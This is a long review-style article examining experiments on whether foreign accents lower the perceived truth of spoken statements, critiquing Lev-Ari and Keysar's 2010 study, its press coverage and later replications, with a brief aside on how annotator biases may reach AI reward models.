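# Foreign accents, unfamiliar dialects and perceived credibility

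## How an accent could change whether a statement is believed

Researchers have studied whether people believe a statement less when they hear it in a foreign accent or an unfamiliar dialect. In the usual experiment, listeners hear short factual claims that few of them can check from memory and rate how true each one is. For example, they might hear "Ants don't sleep" from someone who grew up speaking English or from someone who learned it as an adult. The words and the evidence for the claim are the same in both cases. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) reported that American listeners rated such statements as less true in a foreign accent, and attributed this to the extra effort of understanding the speech. Several later experiments found no such drop. Researchers still disagree about whether the effect is real and what causes it when it appears. The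 answer would matter to people who testify in court, apply for jobs or report the news in a second language.

### Accent, understanding and effort

A foreign accent can affect speech in several ways, which do not always occur together. Accentedness is how different the speech sounds from the listener's norm. Intelligibility is how much of it the listener understands correctly, which researchers usually measure by having listeners write down what they heard. Comprehensibility is how easy the listener says it was to understand.

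In a 1995 study, Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing separately measured how much listeners understood (intelligibility), how easy they found it to understand (comprehensibility) and how strong they thought the accent was (reprinted with the researchers' commentary in Levis, Derwing and Munro, 2022, *The Evolution of Pronunciation Teaching and Research*). Ten native speakers of Mandarin and two of Canadian English described a cartoon story. Eighteen native English listeners transcribed 36 short excerpts and rated each from 1 to 9 for ease of understanding, then rated the strength of the accents four days later. More than half of their transcriptions of the Mandarin speakers had no errors. The five excerpts that all 18 listeners transcribed perfectly came from Mandarin speakers, yet the accent ratings for those excerpts varied widely. Comprehensibility ratings correlated with transcription accuracy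 for 15 of the 18 listeners, but accent ratings did so for only five. Huensch and Nagle (2022), in *Revisiting the moderating effect of speaker proficiency*, studied 42 learners of Spanish and 80 native listeners and similarly found that comprehensibility was related to intelligibility but accentedness was not.

Crowther, Holden and Urada (2022), in *Second language speech comprehensibility*, note that listeners commonly transcribe non-native speech accurately while calling it hard to understand. Munro and Derwing (1995), in *Processing Time, Accent, and Comprehensibility*, timed twenty native English listeners as they judged whether statements by ten English and ten Mandarin speakers were true or false. The listeners needed more time for the Mandarin-accented statements. Statements they rated as hard to understand tended to take longer, but the strength of the accent showed no relation to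 the time taken.

The strength of an accent is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. An experiment that compares a heavy accent with a mild one may not be comparing hard speech with easy speech, and listeners who believe statements in the heavy accent just as much may have had no trouble understanding them.

Message credibility is how true listeners judge a statement to be, which is separate from how honest or competent they think the speaker is. A listener may think a speaker sincere but mistaken, or may know that the speaker is only reading from a card. Lev-Ari and Keysar told listeners that the speakers were reciting sentences supplied by the experimenter, so the speakers' own knowledge should have had no bearing on how true the sentences seemed. Because the two judgments are separate, a finding that listeners trust accented speakers less does not establish that they would disbelieve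 a particular sentence.

### From effort to disbelief

The proposed link between difficulty in listening and disbelief comes from research on processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in text or speech. Repetition, rhyme, sharp print and clear sound all increase it. Schwarz (2021) and three co-authors review several decades of fluency experiments and explain how this feeling affects judgments unrelated to its cause. People notice that something was easy or hard, but they are much less sensitive to why, and they infer a reason from the question they are answering. Someone judging whether a word appeared earlier takes ease as a sign that it did, while someone judging how long the word stayed on the screen takes the same ease as a sign that it stayed a long time. Both rules of thumb are sound in general, since familiar words and long displays are easier to read. Applying them to ease that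 came from another source is a mistake psychologists call misattribution.

On this view, a listener who hears "Ants don't sleep" in a difficult accent strains briefly to understand it, then takes the strain as a reason to doubt the statement. If so, people should stop treating the feeling as evidence once they recognise its source, which experimenters can test. Schwarz and his co-authors cite an experiment in which the difficulty of reading a font no longer affected readers' choices once they realised that the font was to blame.

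Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements that are easier to process seem truer, without using a speaker. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Half named well-known cities and half obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were somewhat harder. Students judged the easy statements true more often. Their answers to the harder ones were at chance level, so the result looks more like extra belief in easy text than disbelief in hard text. The difference was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) put it at 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for the effect of repeating a statement, a figure from a pooled analysis of 70 studies.

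People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. An experimenter therefore cannot play the same sentence to one listener in two accents and compare the ratings, because the repetition would tend to raise the second one. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that it is reasonable to use ease of processing as a cue to truth. If most of the statements a person meets are true, then true statements recur more often, and repetition makes them easier to process.

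Their argument rests on Bayes' theorem, and a small example with invented figures shows how it works. Take a set of statements, half of them true. Say that 60% of the true ones feel easy, because the reader has met them before, and 40% of the false ones do. The chance that an easy statement is true is then

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6,

which beats a coin toss. Now let the ease come only from the speaker's accent. An accent makes true and false sentences equally hard, so the two percentages are equal, the formula gives 0.5, and the feeling carries no information. A listener who goes on using it is applying a good rule to the wrong case.

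If people learned the rule from experience, different experience should change it. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach trained participants on statements with obvious answers, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold." One group saw every true statement in clear print and every false one in faint print, and another group saw the reverse. Participants then judged claims too obscure for them to know, and the group with the reversed training judged the faint ones true more often. The reversal also carried over from print contrast to repetition.

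Silva and colleagues later found that it did not carry over when they varied colour and repetition independently, and that the link between repetition and truth was harder to retrain than the one between colour and truth. So people may be able to tell some sources of ease apart, which weakens any inference from coloured print to accented speech. The print experiments make the accent effect plausible, but establishing it requires experiments with accented speech.

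### Four accounts and what would separate them

Processing difficulty is one of four explanations, and the only one in which the listener's attitude to foreigners plays no part. A second is in-group preference. People favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily, and an accent marks a speaker as an outsider within moments. A third is stereotypes about specific groups. Listeners have learned to think of a particular group as clever, unreliable or provincial, and the accent reminds them of that reputation. *From accent to content* (2025), a Spanish study of listeners from Madrid and the Canary Islands, describes these three explanations and the pattern of ratings that each would produce alone.

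But a listener who takes an accented speaker for a learner may be more lenient than they would be with a native speaker, for example by putting an odd claim down to a slip in wording. Accented statements could then seem as credible as native speakers' statements, or more so.

| Account | Same accent, made easier to understand | Same text, different label for the speaker | Listeners from both groups |
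|---|---|---|---|
| Processing difficulty | The gap in belief shrinks | No change | Each group doubts the accent it finds harder |
| In-group preference | Little change | Belief falls when the label marks an outsider | Each group favours its own accent |
| Group stereotypes | Little change | Belief follows the reputation of the group named | Both groups doubt the accent with less prestige |
| Leniency | Little change while the speaker still sounds foreign | Belief holds or rises when the label says "non-native" | Native listeners go easier on learners; no clear prediction for the learners |

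None of these comparisons isolates the effect of difficulty. Researchers usually make an accent easier to understand by letting listeners practise on it. In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated such an experiment, in which British listeners heard eight short passages in either Polish-accented or British-accented English before rating trivia statements in both accents. If difficulty causes disbelief, practice with Polish-accented speech should narrow the gap in belief between the two accents. But this practice might also make Poles seem less foreign, which would narrow the gap on the in-group account too. The researchers therefore added a six-item questionnaire about Polish migrants to check whether listeners with stronger stereotypes also showed a larger gap.

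Poor sound quality makes a speaker harder to follow without changing who the speaker is, so it can be used to test the effect of difficulty alone. Schwarz and his co-authors report that when scientists' talks and radio interviews were poorly recorded, people found them less compelling, and thought the scientists less smart and the research less important. This is good evidence that difficulty alone can lower a speaker's standing, though the listeners were not rating whether individual statements were true.

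If a study changes only how the speaker is labeled, the words and their difficulty stay the same, so any shift in belief must come from the listener's or reader's idea of the speaker. A null result would not show whether processing difficulty affects belief.

Testing listeners from both groups separates stereotypes from the other explanations fairly well, because only stereotypes predict that people will doubt their own accent. It is less useful for separating difficulty from in-group preference, since both predict that each group will doubt the other. *From accent to content* partly addresses this by using unequal exposure. Canary Islanders constantly hear the Castilian accent of Madrid on radio and television, while people in Madrid hear much less Canarian speech. If difficulty is the cause, the gap should be smaller among the islanders, whereas simple group preference gives no reason to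 expect a smaller gap.

An accent's effect may also depend on whether each listener hears one accent or a mixture. Schwarz and his co-authors stress that people react more to changes in how easily they can process information than to a constant level of ease, so a mixture should strengthen any effect of difficulty. *From accent to content* similarly argues that a contrasting accent may bring stereotypes to mind more strongly. An effect that appears only when listeners hear a mixture would fit either explanation.

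More than one of these accounts can be true at once. Lev-Ari and Keysar expected that outside the laboratory a negative stereotype would add to the effect of processing difficulty and a positive one would reduce it. Leniency could also offset part of that effect. An average difference of zero between accented and native statements may therefore mean that the accent had no effect, or that two opposite effects were about the same size.

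Researchers also disagree about the labels. Studies in this field generally call people native (L1) speakers if they acquired the language in early childhood and non-native (L2) speakers if they learned it later, but they draw the line in different places. Barlow and colleagues put both terms in quotation marks when they describe earlier work. They consider the terms vague and potentially harmful, and they cite an argument that unstated differences in definition may be one reason why findings in psychology fail to replicate. They also ask whether the English of Polish migrants in Britain is itself a variety of British English. Their own 216 listeners all counted English as a native language, but 93 of them had studied or knew some French, which the label "native speakers" alone would not have shown.

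### From listeners to people who rate text

Companies that build AI language models pay annotators to judge or write responses for training or testing a model. Annotators are commonly asked to read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores new responses. Those scores then steer the language model's own training, so a leaning that many annotators share can reach the finished model.

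Annotators mostly read responses, so they usually don't hear an accent, but some responses are still easier to read than others. Schwarz and his co-authors note that a person's native language affects which combinations of words feel familiar. Two annotators with different first languages might find different responses easier to read and, if they mistake ease for accuracy, prefer different ones. This assumes that something like the processing-difficulty account holds for text. If accented speakers instead lose credibility because of prejudice, that prejudice would have little effect on a response with no visible author, unless the wording suggests who wrote it.

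## The 2010 experiments that started the dispute

Lev-Ari and Keysar ran two small experiments at the University of Chicago with the same nine speakers. In the first, listeners rated statements as slightly less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. In the second, the researchers warned listeners that hard-to-follow speech might sway them, and only the heavier accents still lowered the ratings. The experiments give reasonable evidence of a small difference in ratings for these speakers, but much weaker evidence that the effort of understanding them caused it.

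### Experiment 1: the basic effect

Each of the nine speakers recorded the same 45 trivia statements, such as that giraffes can outlast camels without water. Three spoke English natively, three had a mild foreign accent and three a heavy one. The mild group's native languages were Polish, Turkish and Austrian German, and the heavy group's were Korean, Turkish and Italian. Four native English speakers had sorted the accents beforehand by rating how difficult each speaker was to understand, so "mild" and "heavy" in this study mean easier and harder to understand, the distinction required for a test of processing difficulty.

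Thirty native speakers of American English took part, and the researchers dropped two who guessed the purpose. The other 28 each heard all 45 statements, 15 at each accent level. The researchers rotated the speakers, so some listeners heard a given statement from a native speaker and others heard it from an accented one. This ensured that the accented speakers did not have less plausible statements than the native speakers. Two more native speakers read 17 examples and fillers, which made the accents less conspicuous.

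The researchers wanted the messenger instruction to be convincing, so that listeners would accept that the speakers were only reading aloud. They had each listener first record five trivia statements, supposedly for future participants. The experimenter revealed which of the five were true only after the recording, and said that the voices listeners were about to hear belonged to earlier participants who had done the same thing. Because listeners had just read out claims without knowing whether they were true, they could see that a speaker's background had no bearing on the facts.

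Listeners marked each statement on a 14 cm line from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the researchers measured the distance from the false end. The averages were 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for mild accents and 6.84 cm for heavy ones. Mild and heavy accents therefore scored 0.64 and 0.75 cm lower than native speech, or 4.6% and 5.4% of the line. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 7 cm. Listeners were mostly unsure whether the statements were true and leaned a little towards "true" when the speaker was native, so it would be an exaggeration to say that they disbelieved the accented speakers.

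The researchers tested whether the gaps were due to chance with a mixed model, a form of regression that accounts for differences in how trusting listeners are and how plausible statements are. Adding accent improved the model's fit (χ² = 10.3, p < 0.01), and both accent levels differed from native speech (t = −2.74 for mild and −2.77 for heavy).

It is harder to say how large the effect was relative to the usual variation between listeners. The reported standard deviations, 0.26 to 0.36 cm, are implausibly small for guesses on a 14 cm line. They are about the size of the figures labelled as standard errors in the second experiment, so they are probably standard errors too. If so, and if they describe variation across the 28 listeners, the gaps come to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If the printed labels are correct, the effect would be an enormous two standard deviations or so.

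Listeners said they already knew the answer to 6.1% of the statements. Accent seemed to affect ratings of these statements as much as the rest, and Lev-Ari and Keysar inferred that knowing the answer does not reduce the effect of accent. But 6.1% of 1,260 ratings is only about 77, spread over three accent levels, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

Listeners rated statements in mild and heavy accents almost equally true (t = −0.11), even though the four judges had found the heavy speakers harder to understand. This is a more serious difficulty for the researchers' explanation, because if strain lowers belief, more strain should lower it further. If listeners were reacting to foreignness itself, the ratings should be about equal. The researchers suggested that listeners might notice the influence of a heavy accent and partly correct for it. This is possible, but it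 makes the explanation hard to test, since lower ratings for heavy accents would count as an effect of effort and equal ratings as a sign of correction.

### Experiment 2: warning the listeners

The second experiment examined correction more directly. A new group of 27 listeners heard the same recordings, but the researchers told them the study was about whether people are less likely to believe speech that is hard to understand. The researchers also grouped the statements by speaker. For each speaker, listeners heard five statements, rated the truth of each, and then rated how difficult the speaker was to understand.

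| Speakers | Experiment 1: average (cm) | Gap from native | Experiment 2: average (cm) | Gap from native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 | – | 7.47 | – |
| Mild accent | 6.95 | −0.64 (4.6% of the line) | 7.52 | +0.05 (0.4%) |
| Heavy accent | 6.84 | −0.75 (5.4%) | 6.90 | −0.57 (4.1%) |

The warned listeners rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones, but still rated heavily accented statements lower (t = 2.93 against native speech). Lev-Ari and Keysar interpreted this as a partly successful correction. Listeners who knew where the strain came from could apparently discount only a little of it.

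The listeners' difficulty ratings seemed to support this. When the researchers replaced the accent levels in the model with those ratings, statements from speakers whom listeners found harder to understand got lower truth ratings (χ² = 5.85, p < 0.02).

The case for correction depends almost entirely on the average rating for the mild accent, which rose by 0.57 cm between the experiments while the other two averages barely moved. Chance is not an obvious explanation. The gap between mild and native speech changed by 0.69 cm, and the reported averages and t values imply a standard error of roughly 0.3 cm for that change. But the experiments differed in more than the warning. The researchers say the two "cannot be directly compared" because of their procedures, yet their conclusion depends on comparing them.

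Grouping the statements by speaker could have produced the same result without listeners correcting for the effort of understanding an accent. Barlow and colleagues cite evidence that people understand an unfamiliar accent better after even a few seconds of hearing it, so five statements in a row may have been enough practice for the mild accents but not for the heavy ones. Grouping also reduces the switches between easy and hard speech, which may be what listeners notice most. Effort would still be the cause under either explanation.

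The warning may also have led participants to hide any prejudice. After being told that the study concerned belief in hard-to-understand speakers, and then hearing a series of foreign accents, they might have guessed that the researchers were looking for bias. A group that heard the grouped statements without a warning would have helped to separate these possibilities.

The researchers ran one more group, which they mention only in a footnote. It received "different instructions that were irrelevant to the focus of this report", with details available on request. The footnote does not give the group's size or its ratings. If those listeners also rated statements in the three accents, their results would affect how much weight to give two groups of fewer than 30 people each.

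The link between difficulty ratings and truth ratings is weaker support than it first appears. These listeners knew the hypothesis and rated how hard each speaker was to understand right after judging that speaker's statements, so they may have made the two ratings consistent. Because the difficulty ratings replaced accent in the model, the analysis does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of foreignness. The difficulty ratings also improved the model's fit less than the accent levels had (a χ² of 5.85 against 11.3), although they used one parameter instead of two.

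People's ratings of how hard an accent is to understand may depend on how they feel about the speakers. Shum, Tse and Wright (2026), in *Comprehension under threat*, studied 691 Cantonese-speaking undergraduates in Hong Kong. Some heard people from Mainland China speaking Cantonese with a Putonghua (Mandarin) accent. Students who saw Mainland Chinese people as more of a threat rated these speakers as harder to understand, by 0.29 points for each extra point on a five-point threat scale. Perceived threat was not linked in this way to ratings of native Cantonese speakers, or of Hong Kong people speaking accented Putonghua. The study is correlational, and the students answered the questions about threat last, so it cannot establish whether the perceived threat or the difficulty came first. Still, it is a reason not to assume that difficulty ratings measure effort without being affected by prejudice.

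### Three voices for each accent

The results also depend heavily on a few speakers. Voices differ in many ways besides accent, including pitch, pace and confidence, and some people sound more convincing than others. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment needs several examples of a category whenever those examples might differ. Lev-Ari and Keysar used several speakers, but only three for each accent level.

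Their model allowed for variation among listeners and among statements, but not among speakers. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, describe this kind of omission as pervasive in their field. Wolsiefer explains in later work on implicit measures that findings from such analyses extend to new participants only if researchers use exactly the same stimuli. In this case, the p-values indicate that other listeners would probably rate these nine speakers similarly, but they are much weaker evidence of how listeners would rate nine different speakers.

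Suppose, as an invented example, that one of the three heavily accented speakers sounded hesitant and that listeners therefore rated her statements 2 cm lower. That alone would lower the average for heavy accents by 0.67 cm, about the size of the gap in both experiments. The second experiment does not rule this out, because it used the same recordings. A fixed quirk of one voice could explain why ratings of the heavy accents did not recover, though not why ratings of the mild ones did.

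Later researchers have used more voices. For an Italian experiment reported in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (2024), Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete recorded 20 native speakers and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries.

The speakers at the two accent levels also differed in nationality, since Turkish was the only native language found at both levels. The lower ratings for heavy accents in the second experiment might therefore have come from attitudes to Korean or Italian accents. Lev-Ari and Keysar acknowledge this limitation, but reply that prejudice would not have produced different patterns in the two experiments, and that listeners could not name the speakers' native languages when asked afterwards. The first reply is weak if a warning can make people suppress a prejudice.

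### Could the messenger instruction remove prejudice?

The second reply assumes that listeners need to know where an accent comes from before they can be prejudiced against it. In *What's in an accent*, Roessel, Schoel and Stahlberg (2018) tested something close to this with 93 participants at a German university. They used implicit association tests, in which people sort words and recordings as quickly as they can with two keys. Researchers infer a negative association if people are slower when accented speech shares a key with positive words than when it shares one with negative words. The words used to test trust included the German for "credible", "honest" and "deceptive".

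Each participant heard native German alongside a French, Italian, Turkish or Russian accent. In earlier checks, people could generally recognise the French and Russian accents but not the Italian and Turkish ones. All four accents, even the two that people generally could not recognise, produced a negative bias on trust, competence and general feeling. The size of the bias did not differ reliably between accents, but with only about 20 people per accent, the study could have missed modest differences.

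The effort of listening to accented speech may have contributed to that bias. In another experiment, Roessel and colleagues removed the sound and had people sort only the written labels "accent" and "standard German". The 31 people who took that version still showed a negative association between accent and trust, although it was close to zero for those who did the tasks in one of the two orders. Because they heard no speech, listening effort during the task cannot explain the association. Neither experiment asked anyone whether a statement was true, so they do not establish that prejudice lowered the ratings in Chicago, but they do undermine the argument that listeners who couldn't identify the accents couldn't have been prejudiced.

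The messenger instruction deals well with prejudice about what the speaker knows. A listener who thinks "this person is foreign, so she probably doesn't know much about giraffes" has no basis for that inference once she knows that the speaker is reading from a script. But a listener can also react automatically, without any such reasoning. A foreign voice may cause slight unease, which the listener then mistakes for doubt about the sentence. Berson (2014) raised this objection in *A foreign accent causes doubt*, a post to a linguistics mailing list. He gave the example of a listener who mistrusts Arabs and hears a Middle Eastern accent, and asked how knowing that the speaker is only a messenger would remove that mistrust.

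The processing-difficulty account makes this objection harder to answer. According to that account, an irrelevant feeling of strain affects listeners' ratings even though they know the speaker is only reading aloud. If the instruction does not keep strain from affecting the ratings, there is little reason to expect it to keep out dislike. Listeners in both experiments received the instruction, so the results also do not show how much prejudice it removed.

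Lorenzoni and colleagues argue that the design could also encourage prejudice because each listener heard native and foreign speakers in the same session. This invites comparison and may lead people to sort the voices into "us" and "them". The Chicago researchers' fillers may have made the accents less prominent, but nearly half of the recordings still had a foreign accent.

Lev-Ari and Keysar did not deny that prejudice affects accented speakers in ordinary life. They assumed that stereotypes affect judgments later than fluency does, but did not test this. In *Why people trust accents that match their own, even when they shouldn't*, a later article for general readers, Lev-Ari attributes part of the bias to people's preference for their own group and part to difficulty processing accented speech.

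The 2010 experiments could not separate the effect of being hard to understand from the effect of being foreign, because the harder speakers were all foreign and the native speakers were all easy to follow. In *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) wrote that there had been no direct evidence that processing difficulty causes the bias. They presented their own experiment, which gave some listeners practice with an accent, as the first such evidence. They also noted that other researchers had not always replicated the 2010 finding.

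### How the press reported the result

Few of these reservations reached the public. The university announced the study on 19 July 2010 under the headline "Foreign accents make speakers seem less truthful to listeners, research shows", according to UChicago News' *Boaz Keysar* page, which also lists coverage in the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The headline refers to speakers, but the listeners had rated statements. The paper also shifts from statements to speakers when it says that non-native speakers sound less credible.

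HealthDay's *Does a Foreign Accent Hurt Credibility?* (2010) said "the heavier the accent, the lower the score", although the ratings for mild and heavy accents did not differ reliably in the experiment it described. A news story quoted in Angry Asian Man's *americans with accents judged less credible than native speakers* (2010) gave the top of the scale as 10 instead of 14. On a 10-point scale, the native speakers' score of about 7.5 would mean that listeners largely believed them, but the listeners were in fact close to undecided.

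Jarrett (2010) accurately summarized both experiments for British Psychological Society readers under the headline *Speakers with a foreign accent are perceived as less credible*, which stated the finding as a general fact. Scientific American's *Why the Brain Doubts a Foreign Accent* extended the finding to job seekers, court witnesses and college instructors, who might lose credibility "for reasons that have nothing to do with xenophobia per se". Accent Reduction Miami (2012), the blog of an accent-coaching business, reposted the *USA Today* story as confirmation that Americans find people with accents less credible, and said this was the main reason its clients wanted to lose their accents.

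## Repeat experiments comparing accented and native statements

Researchers in the United States and Europe have since repeated the core of the Chicago experiment, asking listeners to rate the truth of obscure statements spoken in native and foreign accents. Most found that listeners did not generally believe the accented statements less. The clearest exception was among non-native English speakers, who did believe them less, and who believed speakers with their own accent no more than speakers with other foreign accents.

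Several of these experiments used English. Souza and Markman tested native listeners in Texas and found no effect, as reported in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (2013). Czech researchers then asked whether learners of English believe other learners more readily than native listeners do. *Interlanguage Speech Credibility Benefit* (Petráž, 2014), a master's thesis, reported a bias among American listeners but none among Czech ones. *Is there an interlanguage speech credibility benefit?* (Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž, 2016) reported nearly the opposite pattern. In *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited* (Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl, 2017), students in Prague and Łódź gave non-native speakers lower ratings. The same paper describes an experiment by Ladina Stocker in Switzerland that found no effect.

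Other teams also found no drop in belief for accented statements. Foucart, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Foreignness or Processing Fluency?*, recorded listeners' brain activity as well as their judgments. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021), in *Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?*, compared familiar and unfamiliar accents in French. Truong and Weber (2024), in *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*, studied adult learners of German but compared them with children, not native adults.

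| Study | Listeners | Speakers | Scale | Accented against native statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souza and Markman, Study 2 | 65 native English speakers | 1 native, 2 Brazilian Portuguese, 2 Korean | Truth, 1 to 10 | No difference |
| Souza and Markman, Study 3 | 60 native English speakers | 3 native, 1 Brazilian Portuguese, 1 Iranian, 1 Korean | Estimated price of a product | No difference |
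| Petráž | 6 Americans, 18 Czechs, 7 others | 4 American, 4 Czech | Truth, 18 points | Lower among the Americans only |
| Podlipský and colleagues | Native and non-native listeners | Native and foreign-accented speakers of English | Truth ratings | No difference for native listeners; non-native listeners tended to trust native speakers more |
| Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl | 82 Czechs, 39 other non-native speakers | 3 British, 3 American, 3 Czech, 3 other non-native | Truth, 7 points | Lower overall, but American and Czech speakers did not differ |
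| Stocker | 194 French speakers, 183 Swiss-German speakers | A man and a woman for each foreign accent | Truth ratings | No difference |
| Foucart and colleagues | Listeners fitted with electrodes | Native and foreign speakers | Truth judgments and brain response | No difference |
| Wetzel and colleagues | Native French speakers | Familiar and unfamiliar accents, native and foreign | Truth ratings | No difference |
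| Truong and Weber | 49 and 27 native German speakers | 4 adult learners, 4 native adults, 4 native children | Truth, 14 cm line | Not compared directly |

### Native listeners in Texas

Souza and Markman's Study 2 followed the original design closely. Undergraduates at the University of Texas heard 48 trivia statements and rated each from "definitely false" to "definitely true". One native English speaker read 16 of them, Brazilian Portuguese speakers read 16, and Korean speakers read 16. Two more native speakers read 20 fillers. The average ratings for the three accents barely differed (F(2,128) = 0.18, p = 0.83). The F statistic compares the differences between accents with those expected by chance, so a value near or below 1 gives no evidence that accent affected the ratings.

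A separate group of 28 people had confirmed that the Brazilian and Korean speakers sounded much more accented than the native speaker, but the researchers did not ask anyone how hard these recordings were to understand. Study 2 is therefore evidence that sounding foreign does not in itself make a speaker's statements less believable. It is much weaker evidence about whether being hard to understand does, as Souza and Markman acknowledge.

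They also do not mention giving the messenger instruction, and leaving it out should have made a drop in ratings more likely.

In Study 3 the researchers did measure how hard the speakers were to understand. Sixty students read the specifications of six products, such as a camera's resolution, and heard a spoken customer review after each. Half of the reviews were positive and half negative, and half came from native speakers. The students then estimated what each product should cost. Another 24 people had rated the non-native reviewers as harder to understand, at 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.05 for the native reviewers.

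The students clearly listened to the reviews, since their estimates averaged 0.44 after a positive review and 0.17 after a negative one, on a scale from 0 (the lowest price offered) to 1 (the highest). The reviewer's accent had no reliable effect on the estimates overall or on how much a positive or negative review moved them.

The second comparison is the one that matters, because Souza and Markman expected students to give less weight to reviews that were hard to follow. A positive review would then raise the price less if it was accented, and a negative one would lower it less, so the average for accented reviews might not change. Detecting this pattern takes a lot of data, and each student heard only six reviews, one or two for each combination of accent and opinion. Given how much the estimates varied, the standard error of the comparison was probably about 0.05. If students had given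 accented reviews a tenth less weight, the difference would have been only 0.027. The study could have reliably detected the pattern only if students had given accented reviews about half as much weight as native ones.

Study 3 rules out a drastic loss of influence when speech is moderately hard to understand. A price estimate also differs from a truth rating, because a student can accept everything a reviewer says about a camera and still think the camera is overpriced.

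### Few voices, many listeners

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a fairly large one, depending on how precise the experiment was.

For Study 2, a rough calculation is possible. In a related experiment with the same statements, Souza and Markman's listeners gave ratings with a standard deviation of 2.85 points. If ratings in Study 2 varied as much, the standard error of the gap between two accents, with 16 statements for each and 65 listeners, would be about

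2.85 × √(2/16) / √65 ≈ 0.12 points.

The gaps in the 2010 experiment were 4.6% and 5.4% of the line, or between 0.4 and 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is more than three standard errors, so Study 2 had enough listeners to detect an effect of the original size.

Its weakness is in the speakers, because the calculation ignores differences between individual voices and a single woman represented native English.

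Suppose, as an invented figure, that speakers with the same accent differ in how convincing they sound, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The choice of speakers then adds its own error to the gap between two accents:

0.3 × √(1/number of native speakers + 1/number of accented speakers).

With one native and two Brazilian speakers, the error from the speakers is 0.37 points, three times the error from the listeners and almost as large as the effect the researchers were looking for. Testing more listeners would not reduce it. With 20 speakers on each side, as in the Italian experiment by Lorenzoni and colleagues, it would fall below 0.1 points.

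The same formula applies to positive results. Lev-Ari and Keysar used three speakers for each level of accent, so the formula gives an error of 0.24 points on this scale, about half the gap they reported.

Speakers seem to differ in how convincing they sound. Truong and Weber recorded several women for each adult group because their earlier test, with one man and one girl, had suggested that individual vocal qualities might influence credibility ratings. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) reports that trust scores varied substantially between voices in an exploratory test of spoken forecasts. Speakers with Indian and Kenyan accents tended to get the lowest average trust scores. Listeners' decisions after hearing the forecasts did not vary with accent, though they differed somewhat between individual voices, in no clear pattern.

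Souza and Markman suggested that the 2010 finding might have been a false positive, noting that about one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect will pass the usual 5% threshold. Chance variation among listeners is a fairly weak explanation, since the original p-value was below 0.01. An unlucky choice of speakers is a better one, because the original analysis did not allow for it. But Study 2 had fewer speakers than the original experiment, so an unlucky choice could equally explain why it found no effect.

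### Learners of English as listeners

If people doubt accented statements because they take more effort to understand, the effect of an accent should depend on the listener's first language. Learners of a language sometimes understand other learners better than native listeners do, especially when the learners share a first language, an effect called the interlanguage speech intelligibility benefit. A Czech listener who finds Czech-accented English easy to understand should therefore believe it about as readily as native English, and more readily than an American would.

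Petráž tested this prediction at Palacký University in Olomouc. Four American and four Czech speakers recorded trivia statements, and he mixed in noise as loud as the speech to make the task harder. He told the listeners that the speakers had not written the statements. The six American listeners rated American-accented statements as truer than Czech-accented ones. The 18 Czech listeners and the seven with other first languages rated the two about equally.

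Petráž presented the American result as a replication of the 2010 finding, but it rests on only six people, and the gap came from unusually high ratings for American speakers. The Americans' ratings of Czech-accented statements did not differ reliably from the Czech listeners' ratings of the same recordings. If anything, the Americans were more willing to believe familiar voices but did not doubt the foreign ones.

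The statements themselves may also have contributed. Petráž did not rotate them between accents, so every listener heard one set from the Americans and a different set from the Czechs. The two groups of listeners may have known different facts or had different hunches about the statements. The American set cannot simply have been more plausible, because the Czech listeners would then have rated it higher too.

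Petráž concluded that prejudice was the likely cause of the gap, since statements rated harder to understand did not get lower truth ratings. The difficulty ratings came from a separate group that included only three Americans. Three opinions are too few to measure a sentence's difficulty well, so he could easily have missed a real link. He also argued that his American listeners should have been used to the accent, since they had spent an average of four years in the Czech Republic. That gives some reason to doubt that difficulty caused the gap, but four years is also plenty of time to form attitudes, favourable or not.

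The published study by Podlipský and colleagues did not confirm the American result. Native listeners showed no tendency to disbelieve foreign-accented statements. Non-native listeners tended to trust native speakers more, whether or not they shared a first language with the foreign speakers. Those who did found the accented speech easier to understand but did not believe it more.

This is hard to reconcile with the processing-difficulty account, because the listeners who find an accent easiest to follow should doubt it least. Podlipský and colleagues describe native speakers as the learners' models for the language. Learners who have spent years trying to sound like native speakers, and being corrected by teachers when they don't, may come to associate a native accent with being right.

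The researchers did find that native listeners gave moderately lower truth ratings to foreign-accented statements that were harder to understand. They call this limited support for the fluency hypothesis. As Truong and Weber point out, the study tied particular statements to particular speakers, so a statement's content could have affected both its difficulty and truth ratings. For example, a sentence about an obscure animal with an unfamiliar name is harder to understand and may also sound less likely, whoever reads it aloud.

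Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl tested 121 students of English in Prague and Łódź, many more non-native listeners than Petráž had tested. The students rated slightly simplified versions of the 2010 statements. The 12 speakers were three British, three American, three Czech, and one each from French, Egyptian Arabic and Russian backgrounds. The researchers prepared two versions of the test, so that a statement read by a native speaker in one was read by a non-native speaker in the other. They repeatedly told the students to concentrate on the content and asked them to avoid the middle of the scale. They also explained that the speakers were only reading the statements.

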